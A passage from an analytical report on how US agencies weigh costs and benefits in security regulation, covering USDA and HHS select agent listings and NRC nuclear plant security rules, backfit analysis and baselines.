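USDA introduced its tiers in October 2012. *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2012), the department's final rule, put the viruses that cause foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest into Tier 1, along with three bacteria that HHS also regulates, including the one that causes anthrax. Tier 1 included no plant diseases. USDA also removed or narrowed the entries for more than a dozen agents, including the one that causes mad cow disease. It wanted to reduce the burden on researchers and concentrate on the agents of greatest concern.

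HHS made similar changes in its companion rule. It gave laboratories holding the SARS, Chapare or Lujo viruses until 4 December 2012 to notify CDC, and gave laboratories that had never registered until April 2013 to meet all the requirements (Federal Register, 2012).

USDA's experts first assessed how much damage an attack with each agent could do, considering sickness and deaths, how the agent spreads, the available countermeasures and the economic impact. They then assessed the risk of deliberate misuse, including whether anyone had made the agent into a weapon. These two judgements correspond roughly to the loss from an attack and its probability. USDA did not publish in the rule a judgement of how far registration or Tier 1 controls would lower the loss or the probability.

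A dispute over *Xanthomonas oryzae*, a bacterium that attacks rice, shows how USDA used these judgements. One commenter wanted it off the list because the American climate does not help it spread and American growers plant seed directly, while Asian growers transplant seedlings, which wounds the plants and lets the bacterium in. USDA replied that its concern was deliberate misuse, not natural spread, and that someone had modified the bacterium for use as a weapon in the past. That history is relevant to whether anyone would try again. But if the disease spreads poorly in American fields, an attack would do less damage, so USDA was too quick to call farming practices irrelevant.

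USDA's summary gives no total cost for the rule. The department said it lacked ready information on what each laboratory would need to change, and it referred readers to a table of general observations in its impact analysis. It had kept the requirements general so that each laboratory could find the cheapest way to comply. As with chemical plants, this flexibility made the cost harder to predict. USDA also noted that many laboratories already had some or all of the required measures, which would lower both the cost and the benefit of the rule.

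In 2010, USDA asked the public whether it should divide the list into tiers, and whether security within the top tier, Tier 1, should vary with how a laboratory uses the agent. The second option could have spared some laboratories the full cost of Tier 1. USDA's summary does not give the cost of either alternative or the risk it would remove.

### Why the size of an outbreak does not settle the matter

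The departments have pointed to how much an outbreak can cost instead of estimating how much their rules reduce risk. They justified the 2012 rules by arguing that a single outbreak can cost more than $100 million. In its 2024 revision of the list, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Register, 2024), HHS used a larger example, the anthrax letters. The letters cost the Postal Service $2 billion in lost revenue. Cleaning postal buildings and buying equipment to sanitise mail cost another $3 billion, and cleaning one Senate office building cost more than $23 million. HHS concluded that the benefits of stronger safeguards "greatly exceed" the cost of compliance.

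The size of the loss alone does not support that conclusion, because the rule must also prevent enough outbreaks. To break even, controls costing $10 million a year would have to prevent one $100 million outbreak every ten years, or one repeat of the roughly $5 billion anthrax letter attacks every 500 years. The second target may well be achievable, but neither department estimated whether its rule would meet it.

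The cost of an outbreak also counts as a possible benefit of the select agent rules only if laboratory controls could stop the outbreak. Livestock diseases can arrive with imported animals or meat, and laboratory controls don't reduce the cost of a farm outbreak that starts this way. Counting the cost of every outbreak therefore overstates what the rules can achieve.

The anthrax letters are a better example, but they support some controls more than others. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory who had authorised access to anthrax. Registering the laboratory and improving its locks would have done little to stop him. Assessing and monitoring staff might have done more, so the case somewhat supports the stricter Tier 1 requirements for anthrax. It is little help in deciding whether a less dangerous agent belongs on the list.

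### The 2024 revision

HHS published its revision on 17 December 2024, four years and nine months after first asking for comments. It had already postponed changes to the list in 2017, when it issued other changes to the select agent rules. Taking an agent off the list is still not easy, despite the statute's two-year cycle.

The biggest change was removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause brucellosis in livestock and sometimes infect people, from the list. HHS also moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 and doubled the amount of short paralytic alpha conotoxins (a group of toxins) that laboratories may hold without registering. Its short section on alternatives covers the decisions below.

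| Decision | Alternative | Main reason for rejecting the alternative | Estimated cost or saving for laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove three *Brucella* species | Keep them | Little security benefit; hinders research | About $29,000 saved by each laboratory that no longer has to register |
| Move Nipah virus to Tier 1 | Leave it in the ordinary tier | Breach of the President's order; possible mishandling | No added cost for the eight laboratories registered for it |
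| Raise the conotoxin limit from 100 mg to 200 mg | Keep 100 mg | Inconsistent with limits for similar toxins | Negligible |
| Leave four hantaviruses off the list | Add them | No proof of a severe threat | No figure for adding them |

HHS expected the rule to cost very little, so a short analysis was reasonable. But HHS compared only two options in each row, and others existed. According to Pillai and colleagues, the five agents that the government had earlier identified for removal included *Brucella abortus* and *Brucella suis* but not *Brucella melitensis*. Removing the first two species and keeping the third was an obvious middle option, but HHS did not discuss it in the section on alternatives.

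For the conotoxin limit, HHS used Department of Homeland Security models of attacks in which people inhale or swallow a toxin. It found that the lethal doses of conotoxins were comparable to those of other regulated toxins with a "much higher permissible amount". This is closer to a risk analysis than anything else in the rule. It supports raising the limit but doesn't explain why HHS stopped at 200 milligrams.

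Nine of the ten commenters on Nipah virus opposed the Tier 1 designation. Eight of them said HHS had not justified treating it differently from other select agents in Risk Group 4, which requires the highest level of laboratory safety. HHS answered that Nipah spreads between people, can infect at a low dose, and kills an estimated 40 to 100 per cent of those who catch it. These are good reasons to fear Nipah, but HHS did not show that it was worse than the viruses it left in the lower tier.

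HHS expected that designating Nipah virus as a Tier 1 agent would cost laboratories nothing, because all eight registered for Nipah already held other Tier 1 agents and met the stricter requirements. But it also argued that without the designation, staff might handle the virus incorrectly. The designation would add little protection for now if the laboratories already applied Tier 1 precautions to their Nipah work, and it would probably cost them something if they did not. The main effect may be on laboratories that start Nipah research later, but HHS did not estimate how many would.

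By contrast, HHS kept the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin in Tier 1, although it agreed that they did not meet the standard for that tier. It had proposed to downgrade the bacteria and leave the toxin itself in Tier 1. Nine commenters supported the change, but three objected that one experiment can involve both, so staff would have to work out which rules applied at each step. HHS dropped the downgrade to avoid this confusion. In this case, the public comments improved the comparison by revealing a drawback of the weaker option that HHS had missed.

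When the evidence was incomplete, HHS tended to leave the list as it was. It declined to add hantaviruses because nobody had shown that they posed a severe threat, and it declined to remove monkeypox virus because it needed more data. One commenter wanted to replace the list with a risk-based programme, since a list cannot cover unknown or engineered agents. HHS replied that the statute requires a list. Another commenter suggested controlling genetic material that could be used to build a select agent, and HHS promised to study the risk. The existing programme already covers some of this material, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) calls its restriction to whole genomes a key limitation.

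### What HHS counted when it removed *Brucella*

The case for removing *Brucella* from the list was strong. Brucellosis kills few people, rarely passes from one person to another and responds to antibiotics. Of the 335 comments HHS received in 2020, 325 supported removing at least one species, and in 2024 all 37 comments on the subject were in favour. Many came from laboratories and livestock groups, which would gain from the change, so the count is better evidence of the burden of regulation than of the security risk.

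HHS expected three laboratories, the only ones registered solely for *Brucella*, to leave the programme. It estimated that CDC would save $3,459 on reviewing their procedures and $31,693 on inspecting them, and would spend $13,178 on updating official documents. The net saving should be about $21,974, but HHS reported $8,795.78, which is the answer if the $13,178 is subtracted twice. HHS also described the review as taking three hours a week for six months, or roughly 78 hours for each laboratory, but the $3,459 pays for only 18.

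These errors are far too small to affect the decision. They do suggest that the estimates had little influence on it, because HHS and the commenters cared about better research, and HHS put no dollar value on that benefit. Its estimate of $29,069 for a new registration covers one official's time, at 12 hours a week for eight months. HHS expected no change in costs for the 109 laboratories that also held other select agents. A one-time cost of $29,069 seems unlikely to keep many established laboratories away from *Brucella*. If the controls were really holding back research, as HHS said, they must have done so mostly through burdens other than this cost.

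HHS said it could not measure the added risk of theft, release or use as a weapon, but expected that risk to be minimal. It reasoned that laboratories would keep following the recommended safety practices, although these are guidance and do not replace every security requirement for listed agents. Its conclusion about use as a weapon is plausible, but the literature it relied on and called recent was a 2006 article, then 18 years old, that described *Brucella*'s place among bioterrorism agents as "mainly of historical significance".

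The changes took effect on 16 January 2025. HHS left the other half of its proposal, on matters such as how laboratories inactivate agents and verify their safety systems, for a separate rule. *Trimming tiers* (2025) proposes that researchers run key experiments and set thresholds for reducing the controls on a listed agent. Such experiments could replace some of the expert judgement about how dangerous an agent is, but the cost of controlling it would need separate evidence.

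### Research that the controls slow down or prevent

The best-known evidence on this burden comes from *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010). It examines papers published on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after the two laws, using *Klebsiella*, a bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control. It counts papers, authors, newcomers and collaborations between organisations, and compares the number of papers with the research funding awarded.

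After 2002, researchers in the two fields published more papers, grew in number and formed larger collaboration networks. But Dias and colleagues also found that authors joined and left the select agent fields at a higher rate, which did not happen in the control field. Each paper also cost much more. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reported the inverse of this cost, the number of papers per million dollars of funding.

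| | Papers per $1 million, before | Papers per $1 million, after | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |

In The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said the cost rose about fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola.

The laws may explain only part of this increase, because government funding for the same research was also rising sharply. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the biodefence research budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases grew from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year. Money spent on laboratories or vaccine development may produce few papers, and new research groups take years to publish. If anthrax funding had risen eightfold, the fall from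 17 papers per million dollars to 3 would still have meant about 40 per cent more papers. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable rise in biodefence funding, so comparing it with the other two fields can't separate the effect of the laws from that of the funding.

The difference between the two pathogens doesn't settle this either. Ebola research already required the most secure laboratories, so new rules may have added less to its cost than to that of anthrax research. But anthrax was used in the 2001 letters, so research on it may have attracted more of the new money. Some of the burden also comes from agencies' own rules. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (2012) notes that government agencies working with select agents, including the Defense Department, have added stricter requirements. Changing the HHS list might not remove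 those.

Even a small effect would be large compared with the figures in the 2024 rule. If the controls wasted 1 per cent of a $1.6 billion research budget, the loss would be $16 million a year. HHS and USDA have no standard way to estimate this loss. Berger (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for Opportunity Cost Analysis*, found that no general framework existed for analysing the opportunity costs of biosecurity policies, meaning the research and other work those policies displace.

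Lost research can also offset part of the security benefit. According to *Pathogen Security*, Casadevall and Relman argue that the controls may hinder work on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable to biological threats. The usual break-even formula leaves this effect out because it holds the loss from an attack constant.

Suppose that controls cut the yearly probability of an attack from 2 to 1.5 per cent. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the controls save an expected $50 million a year. But if they also slow vaccine research, and this raises the cost of an attack to $12 billion, the expected loss falls only from $200 million to $180 million a year, a saving of $20 million. If the cost rises above about $13.3 billion, the controls do more harm than good, even before counting what laboratories spend on them. The delayed vaccines might also have saved lives in natural outbreaks.

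## Nuclear plant security: legal duties and baselines that decide the result

The departments that control dangerous pathogens may consider the cost of listing one, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, sometimes may not consider cost. If a security measure is necessary for what the Atomic Energy Act calls adequate protection of the public, the NRC must require it regardless of cost. The NRC can also impose a measure by emergency order and write it into a rule years later. By then the plants have already paid for the measure, so the analysis of the rule excludes that cost. In both cases, the choice between options can be settled before anyone estimates a benefit.

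### Why cost cannot count towards adequate protection

The Atomic Energy Act doesn't define adequate protection, and the NRC has never reduced it to a single number. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule on when it would weigh costs before ordering changes at licensed plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that often criticises the NRC, sued, and in 1987 the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down.

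The court read the Act as creating two levels of protection. The NRC must ensure adequate protection, and it may not consider cost in deciding what that requires. It may also require more than adequate protection, and it may consider cost when it does so. The 1985 rule was vague enough to let the NRC consider cost in both kinds of decision. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to limit cost to the second kind, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989.

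If several methods would provide adequate protection, the plant can still normally choose the cheapest. If the NRC has to prescribe one, it may consider cost.

The court left the NRC to decide where adequate protection ends, and that decision determines whether the NRC has to weigh costs against benefits. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, the NRC ordered some American reactors to have reliable vents for releasing pressure from the containment building. NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* records this 2012 order as a matter of adequate protection, with no cost justification. In 2013 the NRC ordered vents that would also work during a severe accident. It classed this improvement as going beyond adequate protection, so it estimated costs and benefits. The estimated costs exceeded the benefits by $50 million to $77 million for one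 type of reactor and $45 million to $100 million for another. The NRC issued the order anyway, partly because it values having several independent layers of defence.

### Which requirements need a cost justification

The NRC rewrote its backfit rule in 1988. A backfit is a new requirement imposed on a nuclear plant that already has its licence or approval. The NRC applies the rule in three steps.

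The NRC first asks whether the requirement is a backfit. Its *Regulatory Analysis and Backfit Analysis* for the 2009 security rule lists what doesn't count: minor administrative changes, duties to collect or report information, clarifications of existing rules, and voluntary alternatives. It also excludes requirements substantially similar to an earlier order, because a plant that already obeys the order has nothing to change. Requirements for future applicants usually don't count as backfits either, since those applicants don't yet have a licence to rely on.

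If the requirement is a backfit, the NRC asks whether a plant needs it to comply with its licence or existing rules, or to provide adequate protection (including when the NRC has raised the level it regards as adequate). If so, the NRC must document its reasons, but it doesn't have to justify the cost.

Any other backfit must substantially increase protection, and the increase must justify the cost. To decide this, the NRC considers nine factors: the aim of the backfit, the work involved, the change in risk to the public and to workers, the costs to the plant and to the NRC, any added complexity, differences between plants, and whether the backfit is interim or final. The factors don't include whether a weaker or stricter requirement would be better. The NRC compares alternatives, if at all, in the separate regulatory analysis.

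### How earlier orders change the baseline

The NRC issued four security orders to every operating nuclear power plant between February 2002 and April 2003. They covered immediate protective measures, staff access, guard training, and the kind of attack a plant must be able to defeat. Plants added patrols, guard posts and barriers, and checked vehicles farther from the reactor. The NRC had approved all the revised security plans by 29 October 2004.

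When the NRC later turned these orders into rules, it had to choose a baseline, which is its assumption about what would happen without the rule. If it assumed the orders would stay in force anyway, a rule that repeated them would add no cost. If it used the regulations from before the orders as the baseline, the rule's cost would include everything the plants spent to comply with the orders.

The NRC calculated both versions for a rule on emergency preparedness, which includes evacuation plans, sirens and drills. The main baseline in the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfit Analysis* (2010) includes the 2002 order and some voluntary measures. In 2005 the NRC had asked plants what they were doing to prepare for attacks, and all replied that they had made, or planned to make, the improvements the NRC described. The alternative baseline leaves out both the order and the voluntary measures.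 The table gives the costs in millions of 2010 dollars, with future costs discounted at 7 per cent a year.

| | Order and voluntary measures in the baseline | Order and voluntary measures left out |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cost to industry | 32.0 | 59.0 |
| Annual cost to industry | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Industry, over 30 years | 63.3 | 90.3 |
| NRC, over 30 years | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Other government bodies, over 30 years | 7.3 | 15.9 |
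| Total, over 30 years | 73.5 | 110.4 |

(The NRC's second total is about $0.3 million less than the sum of its parts.)

Leaving the order and the voluntary measures out of the baseline raises the cost of the same rule by half. It also changes which parts of the rule look expensive, and so which parts an official looking for savings would consider cutting. On the main baseline, new requirements for drills cost $10.7 million, well below the $18.4 million for keeping evacuation time estimates up to date. On the alternative baseline, the drills cost $25.8 million, while the evacuation estimates still cost $18.4 million because no earlier order had covered them. The cost of setting the conditions under which a plant declares an emergency during an attack rises from about $0.5 million to $6.7 million.

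Both baselines are legitimate. The main one suits a decision on whether to write the orders into the regulations, while the alternative shows what the whole set of measures costs. The NRC noted that plants had already incurred the costs of the order and the voluntary measures, but that no one had previously quantified them. TSA's analysis of its scanners also counted money the agency had already spent. The treatment of voluntary measures will matter again for AI developers, because some have made voluntary safety commitments.

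A baseline that includes the orders removes their benefits from the analysis as well as their costs, so it doesn't necessarily favour the rule. But the NRC described the benefits of the emergency preparedness rule only in words, and it used much the same words for both baselines. It concluded that the rule was justified at a cost of both $73.5 million and $110.4 million. Because the NRC put no figure on the benefits, its analysis doesn't show what cost would have been too high.

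The NRC made the same pair of calculations for a rule on protecting sensitive security information. Its *Draft Revised Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2007) put the rule's cost at $9.1 million with the earlier orders in the baseline and $15.8 million without them, again at a 7 per cent discount rate. The NRC presented the second figure "for informational purposes only". It did no backfit analysis, because it held that any backfits in the rule were necessary for adequate protection.

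### The 2009 security rule

The NRC's largest security rule after September 2001 appeared in March 2009 and applied to 65 sites with 104 operating reactors. Its analysis relied on both a baseline and a legal duty. Some of the rule's requirements repeated the earlier orders, which the NRC included in the baseline. Unlike in its analysis of emergency preparedness, the NRC did not do a second calculation that left those orders out. It also did no backfit analysis for these requirements, on the grounds that they changed nothing at the plants and were necessary for adequate protection in any case. The analysis therefore omits the cost of the main security improvements after 2001, although the rule made them permanent.

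The NRC estimated that the remaining requirements, which were new, would cost plants a one-time $115.7 million plus $38.6 million a year. Over 30 years, this comes to $590 million at a 7 per cent discount rate, or $857 million at 3 per cent. The table shows the largest costs at the 7 per cent rate, in millions of 2008 dollars.

| Requirement | One-time cost | Annual cost | Cost over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
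| Cyber security | 77.6 | 17.9 | 297.1 |
| Security drills and exercises | 0 | 12.1 | 148.4 |
| Keeping records on staff access | 0 | 3.6 | 44.7 |
| Managing conflicts between safety and security | 7.6 | 2.6 | 39.5 |
| Everything else, after savings | 30.5 | 2.4 | 60.5 |
| Total | 115.7 | 38.6 | 590.2 |

The NRC compared its rule with only one alternative, doing nothing, which it believed it could not lawfully choose. It said that doing nothing would directly conflict with its duties under the Atomic Energy Act, because new reactors had never received the orders and the regulations no longer contained the minimum needed for adequate protection.

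Outside groups had proposed stricter options. Three Mile Island Alert, a group formed near the site of the 1979 reactor accident, had asked for armed guards at the entrances to the land that plant owners control. The Union of Concerned Scientists had asked for armed escorts inside the protected area. The NRC rejected both requests in its notice of the final rule, and did not estimate in its regulatory analysis what either would have cost or achieved. It partly granted a third petition, from the Union of Concerned Scientists and a California group, and this led to the requirement on conflicts between safety and security.

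The NRC could easily have used the table to construct weaker options, such as a version of the rule with a narrower cyber security programme or fewer drills, since cyber security and drills make up three-quarters of the cost. It did review each of the 25 provisions that would add costs or savings, as OMB recommends, and decided that every one was necessary and worth its cost.

The record-keeping provision suggests that this review was not very demanding. Plants had to keep records for five years after someone lost the right to enter the site unescorted, at a cost of about $45 million. The benefit the NRC cited was that people in legal disputes over losing access could get their records, which may be fair to the workers but does little for security. The NRC also reported the same $590 million for the backfits as for the whole rule, even though duties to collect information are not backfits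 under its own definitions.

The NRC described the rule's benefits in words because, it said, quantifying them would have required knowing how often people try to sabotage reactors, how often they would succeed with and without the rule, and how much harm a successful attack would do. Of these, break-even analysis needs only the harm. Spread over 30 years, the rule cost about $47 million a year. If a successful attack would cost, say, $50 billion, the rule would break even by preventing one about every 1,050 years across all the sites. Cyber security accounts for half of the cost, so on its own it would break even by preventing one about every 2,100 years. Many readers would find those targets believable, and the calculation would have helped them judge whether the rule was worth its cost.

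Instead, the NRC explained how each requirement would help. Backup power keeps cameras and alarms working when the normal supply fails. Protecting the two alarm stations so that no single act can disable both ensures that the plant can still call for help. These explanations are more specific than those the Department of Homeland Security gave for its chemical plant standards, and they show why each measure is useful, but not whether it is worth the money.

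### The NRC's list of rules justified in words

The NRC later reviewed its own record and listed 15 actions that it had justified with qualitative reasons and might not have been able to justify on the numbers alone. The 2009 security rule had the highest net cost. A rule on drug and alcohol testing, fatigue and similar matters came second, at $445 million to $694 million. The table shows how the NRC classified its main security rules and the net cost it recorded for each, in millions of dollars. The lower figure in each range uses a 7 per cent discount rate and the higher one 3 per cent.

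| Rule | How the NRC treated it under the backfit rule | Net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis threat, 2007 | Adequate protection | None listed |
| Protection of security information, 2008 | Part not a backfit, part adequate protection | 15.8 to 18.8 |
| Power reactor security, 2009 | Part not a backfit, part justified by its benefits | 590.2 to 857.3 |
| Aircraft impact, 2009 | Part not a backfit, part under an "administrative exemption" | 4.9 to 6.0 |
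| Emergency preparedness, 2011 | Part not a backfit, part justified by its benefits | 59.8 to 75.9 |

These figures are not comparable because the security information figure excludes the earlier orders from its baseline, while the emergency preparedness figure includes them and covers only the industry's cost for the backfits. A reader of the list would have to check each analysis to learn this.

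The Commission rejected only one of the 15 actions, a letter to plants about electrical faults after a fire. The NRC's staff had quantified the letter's benefits, and the costs exceeded them by $53 million to $67 million. One rejection proves little, and the Commission approved other actions on the list despite negative figures. But a commissioner can argue against a requirement much more easily when the staff have quantified its benefits.

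### The design basis threat and the court challenge

The rule that may matter most has no listed cost. It sets the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers that a plant's guards, barriers and alarms must be able to defeat. The description covers such things as the attackers' numbers, weapons, vehicles and help from insiders. The public regulation is general and the details are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much a stricter version would have required.

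In 2005 Congress told the NRC to revise the design basis threat by rule and gave it a list of factors to consider, including attacks from the air. The final rule of March 2007 largely wrote the 2003 order into the regulations and added cyber attacks. Because the NRC treated the rule as a matter of adequate protection, it didn't have to show that the benefits justified the cost.

Cost may still have influenced the NRC's decisions. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, a later document on advanced reactors, describes the design basis threat as an adversary that a plant can "reasonably be expected to defend against". What a private company can reasonably do depends partly on what it can afford. GAO reported in 2006 that the NRC's staff had removed some weapons from their draft of the threat after hearing from the industry. GAO said this made it appear that the staff had considered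 what the industry thought it feasible to defend against, as well as what terrorists might do. The NRC denied basing its decisions on cost.

The rule against considering cost gives the NRC a reason to define the threat narrowly. If the definition includes a type of attack, every plant must be able to defeat that attack, whatever the cost. The NRC can weigh cost and require moderate protection against an unlikely attack only if it leaves that attack out of the definition.

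The NRC dealt with aircraft this way. In 2004, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a California campaign group, petitioned it to include air attacks and to require shields of steel beams and cables around existing reactors. The NRC refused both requests in the 2007 rule, saying that the military and aviation security agencies should stop hijacked aircraft and that plants should concentrate on limiting the damage.

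Public Citizen, another campaign group, challenged the rule in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court upheld it in 2009, finding that the NRC had reasonably relied on other parts of the government to prevent air attacks and on the plants to limit the consequences. As with the airport scanners, the judges did not compare the options themselves. The case produced no public estimate of what the shields would have cost or how much risk they would have removed.

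### Design duties for new reactors

The NRC required existing plants to have procedures for responding to a warning about an aircraft, and plans for coping if explosions or fire destroyed a large part of the site. These duties began with the 2002 order and became part of the 2009 security rule. A stricter rule for new reactors, from June 2009, requires designers to assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft hit the plant. They must also include features that keep the reactor core cool or the containment intact, and that protect the spent fuel, with little need for operator action.

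Treating existing plants and future designs differently makes practical sense, because moving a wall on a drawing is much cheaper than moving one at a working reactor. The backfit rule adds to the difference by making requirements for existing plants harder to justify. Shields around an existing reactor would be a backfit, so the NRC would have had to either declare them necessary for adequate protection, and so require them at any cost, or show that they would substantially improve protection and be worth the money. A duty on future designs mostly avoids this choice.

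An earlier proposal shows how little analysis such a duty can involve. In 2006 the NRC's staff proposed that applicants for new reactors assess the security of their designs against attacks in general. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis of Proposed Rule, 10 CFR Parts 50, 52, and 73* (2006) compares the rule only with no action, because the commissioners had already told the staff to write it. The staff put the cost at $192,000 for each full assessment and about $9 million for the industry over 20 years. They described the benefits in words, and said that the backfit rule did not apply because the duty would fall only on future applicants. The rule that the NRC issued covered only aircraft attacks, but it required protective features as well as an assessment.

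The NRC put the net cost of the aircraft rule at $4.9 million to $6.0 million. It justified the rule partly by the uncertainty about aircraft attacks and partly by the reduced risk to the public. It never published a comparable figure for shields at existing plants, so the public can't compare the two options. Shields might have been far too expensive for the protection they offered, but the NRC's decision doesn't show that.

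### Lighter security for advanced reactors

The same two devices can affect a rule that reduces requirements. Several companies are planning "advanced" reactors, which are smaller than today's or use a coolant other than water. Some of these designs might release less radioactive material in an accident or attack, and release it more slowly. In 2018 the Commission agreed to consider lighter security rules for them, and published a proposal in August 2024.

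Under the current rules, a plant needs at least ten armed responders on every shift. The NRC estimates that this takes 50 people at $100,000 each, or $5 million a year. A second alarm station on the site costs at least $1 million to build and needs five staff. The proposal would let a plant have fewer armed responders or share an alarm station elsewhere. To qualify, the plant would have to show that the consequences of an attack would stay below a set limit and that it could still protect itself against the design basis threat.

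According to the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* (2024), changes of this kind could save more than $200 million at a 7 per cent discount rate, and about $400 million at 3 per cent. Yet the NRC put the net benefit of the rule at only $80,000, because its baseline assumed that companies would obtain the same savings without the rule by asking for exemptions. It therefore credited the rule only with avoiding the cost of preparing and reviewing those requests, and subtracted the cost of writing the rule.

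| | Amount, at a 7 per cent discount rate |
|---|---|
| Savings to industry from fewer exemption requests | $340,000 |
| Savings to the NRC from fewer reviews | $200,000 |
| Cost to the NRC of making the rule | $460,000 |
| Net benefit | $80,000 |
| Savings on guards and alarm stations, not counted | More than $200 million |

The result depends almost entirely on that assumption. If companies using the exemption process would have lost just 1 per cent of the $200 million, the rule would save another $2 million, or 25 times its reported net benefit. The NRC acknowledges that the rule would look better if the assumption were wrong. Its formal uncertainty analysis reported 83.1 per cent confidence that the benefits would exceed the costs. That percentage does not reflect uncertainty about the assumption, because the headline figure still excludes the savings on guards and alarm stations.

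Because of this baseline, the cost-benefit analysis also leaves out any loss of security. Fewer guards might make an attack more likely to succeed, but the NRC assumed that plants would have the same lighter security with or without the rule. It said it did not expect the rule to affect public health or property outside the plant. That may be right for a reactor that could release very little radiation, but the eligibility test and the requirement to protect against the design basis threat have to establish this, since the cost-benefit analysis does not address it.

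The NRC did not keep to its own baseline when it explained why it preferred the rule. It said that the savings from having fewer armed responders and changing the alarm station far exceed the cost of implementation, but it had left those savings out because companies could get them without the rule.

The analysis compares only two options, the proposed rule and case-by-case exemptions. The NRC could also have varied the consequence limit that a reactor must meet to qualify, or lowered the minimum number of guards instead of removing it. Either change would have produced the weaker and stricter versions of the rule that OMB asks for.

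### White House review and the revisions due in November 2026

Until February 2025, OIRA did not review the NRC's rules, because Executive Order 12866 exempted independent agencies, whose heads the President traditionally could not dismiss at will. The NRC still chose to follow much of the method. Its own guidelines required regulatory analyses, and it discounted future costs at the 3 and 7 per cent rates in Circular A-4.

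President Trump's order ending the exemption, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, also requires independent agencies to follow the legal interpretations of the President and the Attorney General. OIRA can now ask the NRC why it compared only two options, or why it put earlier orders in the baseline. But OIRA can't tell the NRC to weigh cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, because an executive order can't override the statute the court interpreted in 1987.

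A rule like the 2009 one might not have received the fullest review. The NRC estimated the rule's effect on the economy at $47 million a year, less than half of the $100 million threshold, by spreading the one-time costs over 30 years. But it also assumed that plants would pay all of those costs in 2010, along with the first year's running costs, for a total of $154 million that year. OIRA could reasonably have treated the rule as economically significant on that basis.

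In May 2025 the President ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. The order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, requires the NRC to revise its reactor security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. The NRC had nine months to propose the changes and eighteen months to finish them, so the final rules are due by 23 November 2026. If OIRA took its full 90 days to review each of the proposal and the final rule, its reviews would take up a third of the eighteen months. A short deadline hurt the cost estimates for the chemical plant rule, and this deadline covers far more rules.

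The NRC's past analyses will be of limited help in deciding which security requirements to cut, because they show what many of the requirements cost but not how much risk any of them removes. The 2009 analysis also omits the cost of the measures that began as orders.

When the NRC relaxes a security requirement, it also has to account for its earlier claims about adequate protection. A relaxation that plants may choose to adopt is not a backfit, so the backfit rule's cost test doesn't apply. But the NRC's internal review procedure requires staff to explain why the public would still be adequately protected and why the savings are large enough to justify the change. In 2009 the NRC said that the requirements it had carried over from the orders were necessary for adequate protection, so it didn't have to justify their cost. Even if one of them is expensive, the NRC can't remove it now without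 explaining why it is no longer necessary, for example because the threat has changed or because something else provides the same protection.

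## How outside reviewers and the White House judged the analyses

The weak comparisons in these four fields might be unrepresentative, so reviews that cover many rules are a useful check. OMB asked for advice on the problem in 2003, researchers at the Mercatus Center scored thirteen security rules in 2008, and researchers in a 2021 study asked officials how they choose between options in practice.

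### OMB asks how to value protection from attack

On 3 February 2003, OMB invited the public to suggest how agencies could better evaluate homeland security rules. It asked how an agency might estimate the probability of an attack, the likely damage, and a rule's effect on either, and how to count lost time, convenience and privacy. Agencies had by then issued 58 significant rules in response to 9/11, and OMB said OIRA had given them its full review despite the hurry.

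OMB's *Informing Regulatory Decisions* (2003), the final version of that year's report to Congress, describes 22 replies that dealt with terrorism. Most supported benefit-cost or cost-effectiveness analysis for security rules, and two opposed it. Several warned that guarding one target may send attackers to another. One commenter thought visa and passport checks avoid this problem within the United States because they keep attackers away from every target there. Another wanted the government to intervene in the market for terrorism insurance, because an insurer that covers many targets gains nothing when an attack moves from one of them to another.

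OMB concluded that the same general framework should apply to security rules as to other rules, and that in an emergency agencies should do as much analysis as the situation permits. It did not choose a method for estimating the probability of an attack. It was more definite about privacy, saying that people lose some even when a search is lawful. An agency that can't put a dollar value on that loss can at least report how many people it affects.

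The same report lists 69 rules on homeland security and recovery from the attacks. Of the last 37 on the list, nine have a cost figure and only two have a benefit figure. One of those two, a proposal on ship identification equipment, had costs of $79 million and benefits of $31 million over ten years. An unpublished rule on screening checked baggage would have cost $3.1 billion over ten years, and the list has no figure for its benefits. Many of the 37 rules were too small to need a full analysis, so not every missing figure is a failure.

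Missing monetary estimates affect what Congress learns. OMB's totals for major rules include only rules with monetary estimates for a substantial part of their costs and benefits. If an agency describes a security rule's benefits only in words, the totals omit the rule's costs too.

### The reported softer test

John Graham, who ran OIRA from 2001, reportedly said shortly before he left in early 2006 that security rules would face "a more practical and 'soft' test" than standard cost-benefit analysis and risk assessment. The quotation appears in *Industry Costs Pitted Against Public Needs in Homeland Security Policy*, a commentary by the Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group that strongly opposed the administration's regulatory policy. The group took it from a trade publication's report of a meeting of former OIRA heads. It is unclear from this brief, second-hand quotation what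 the softer test would involve.

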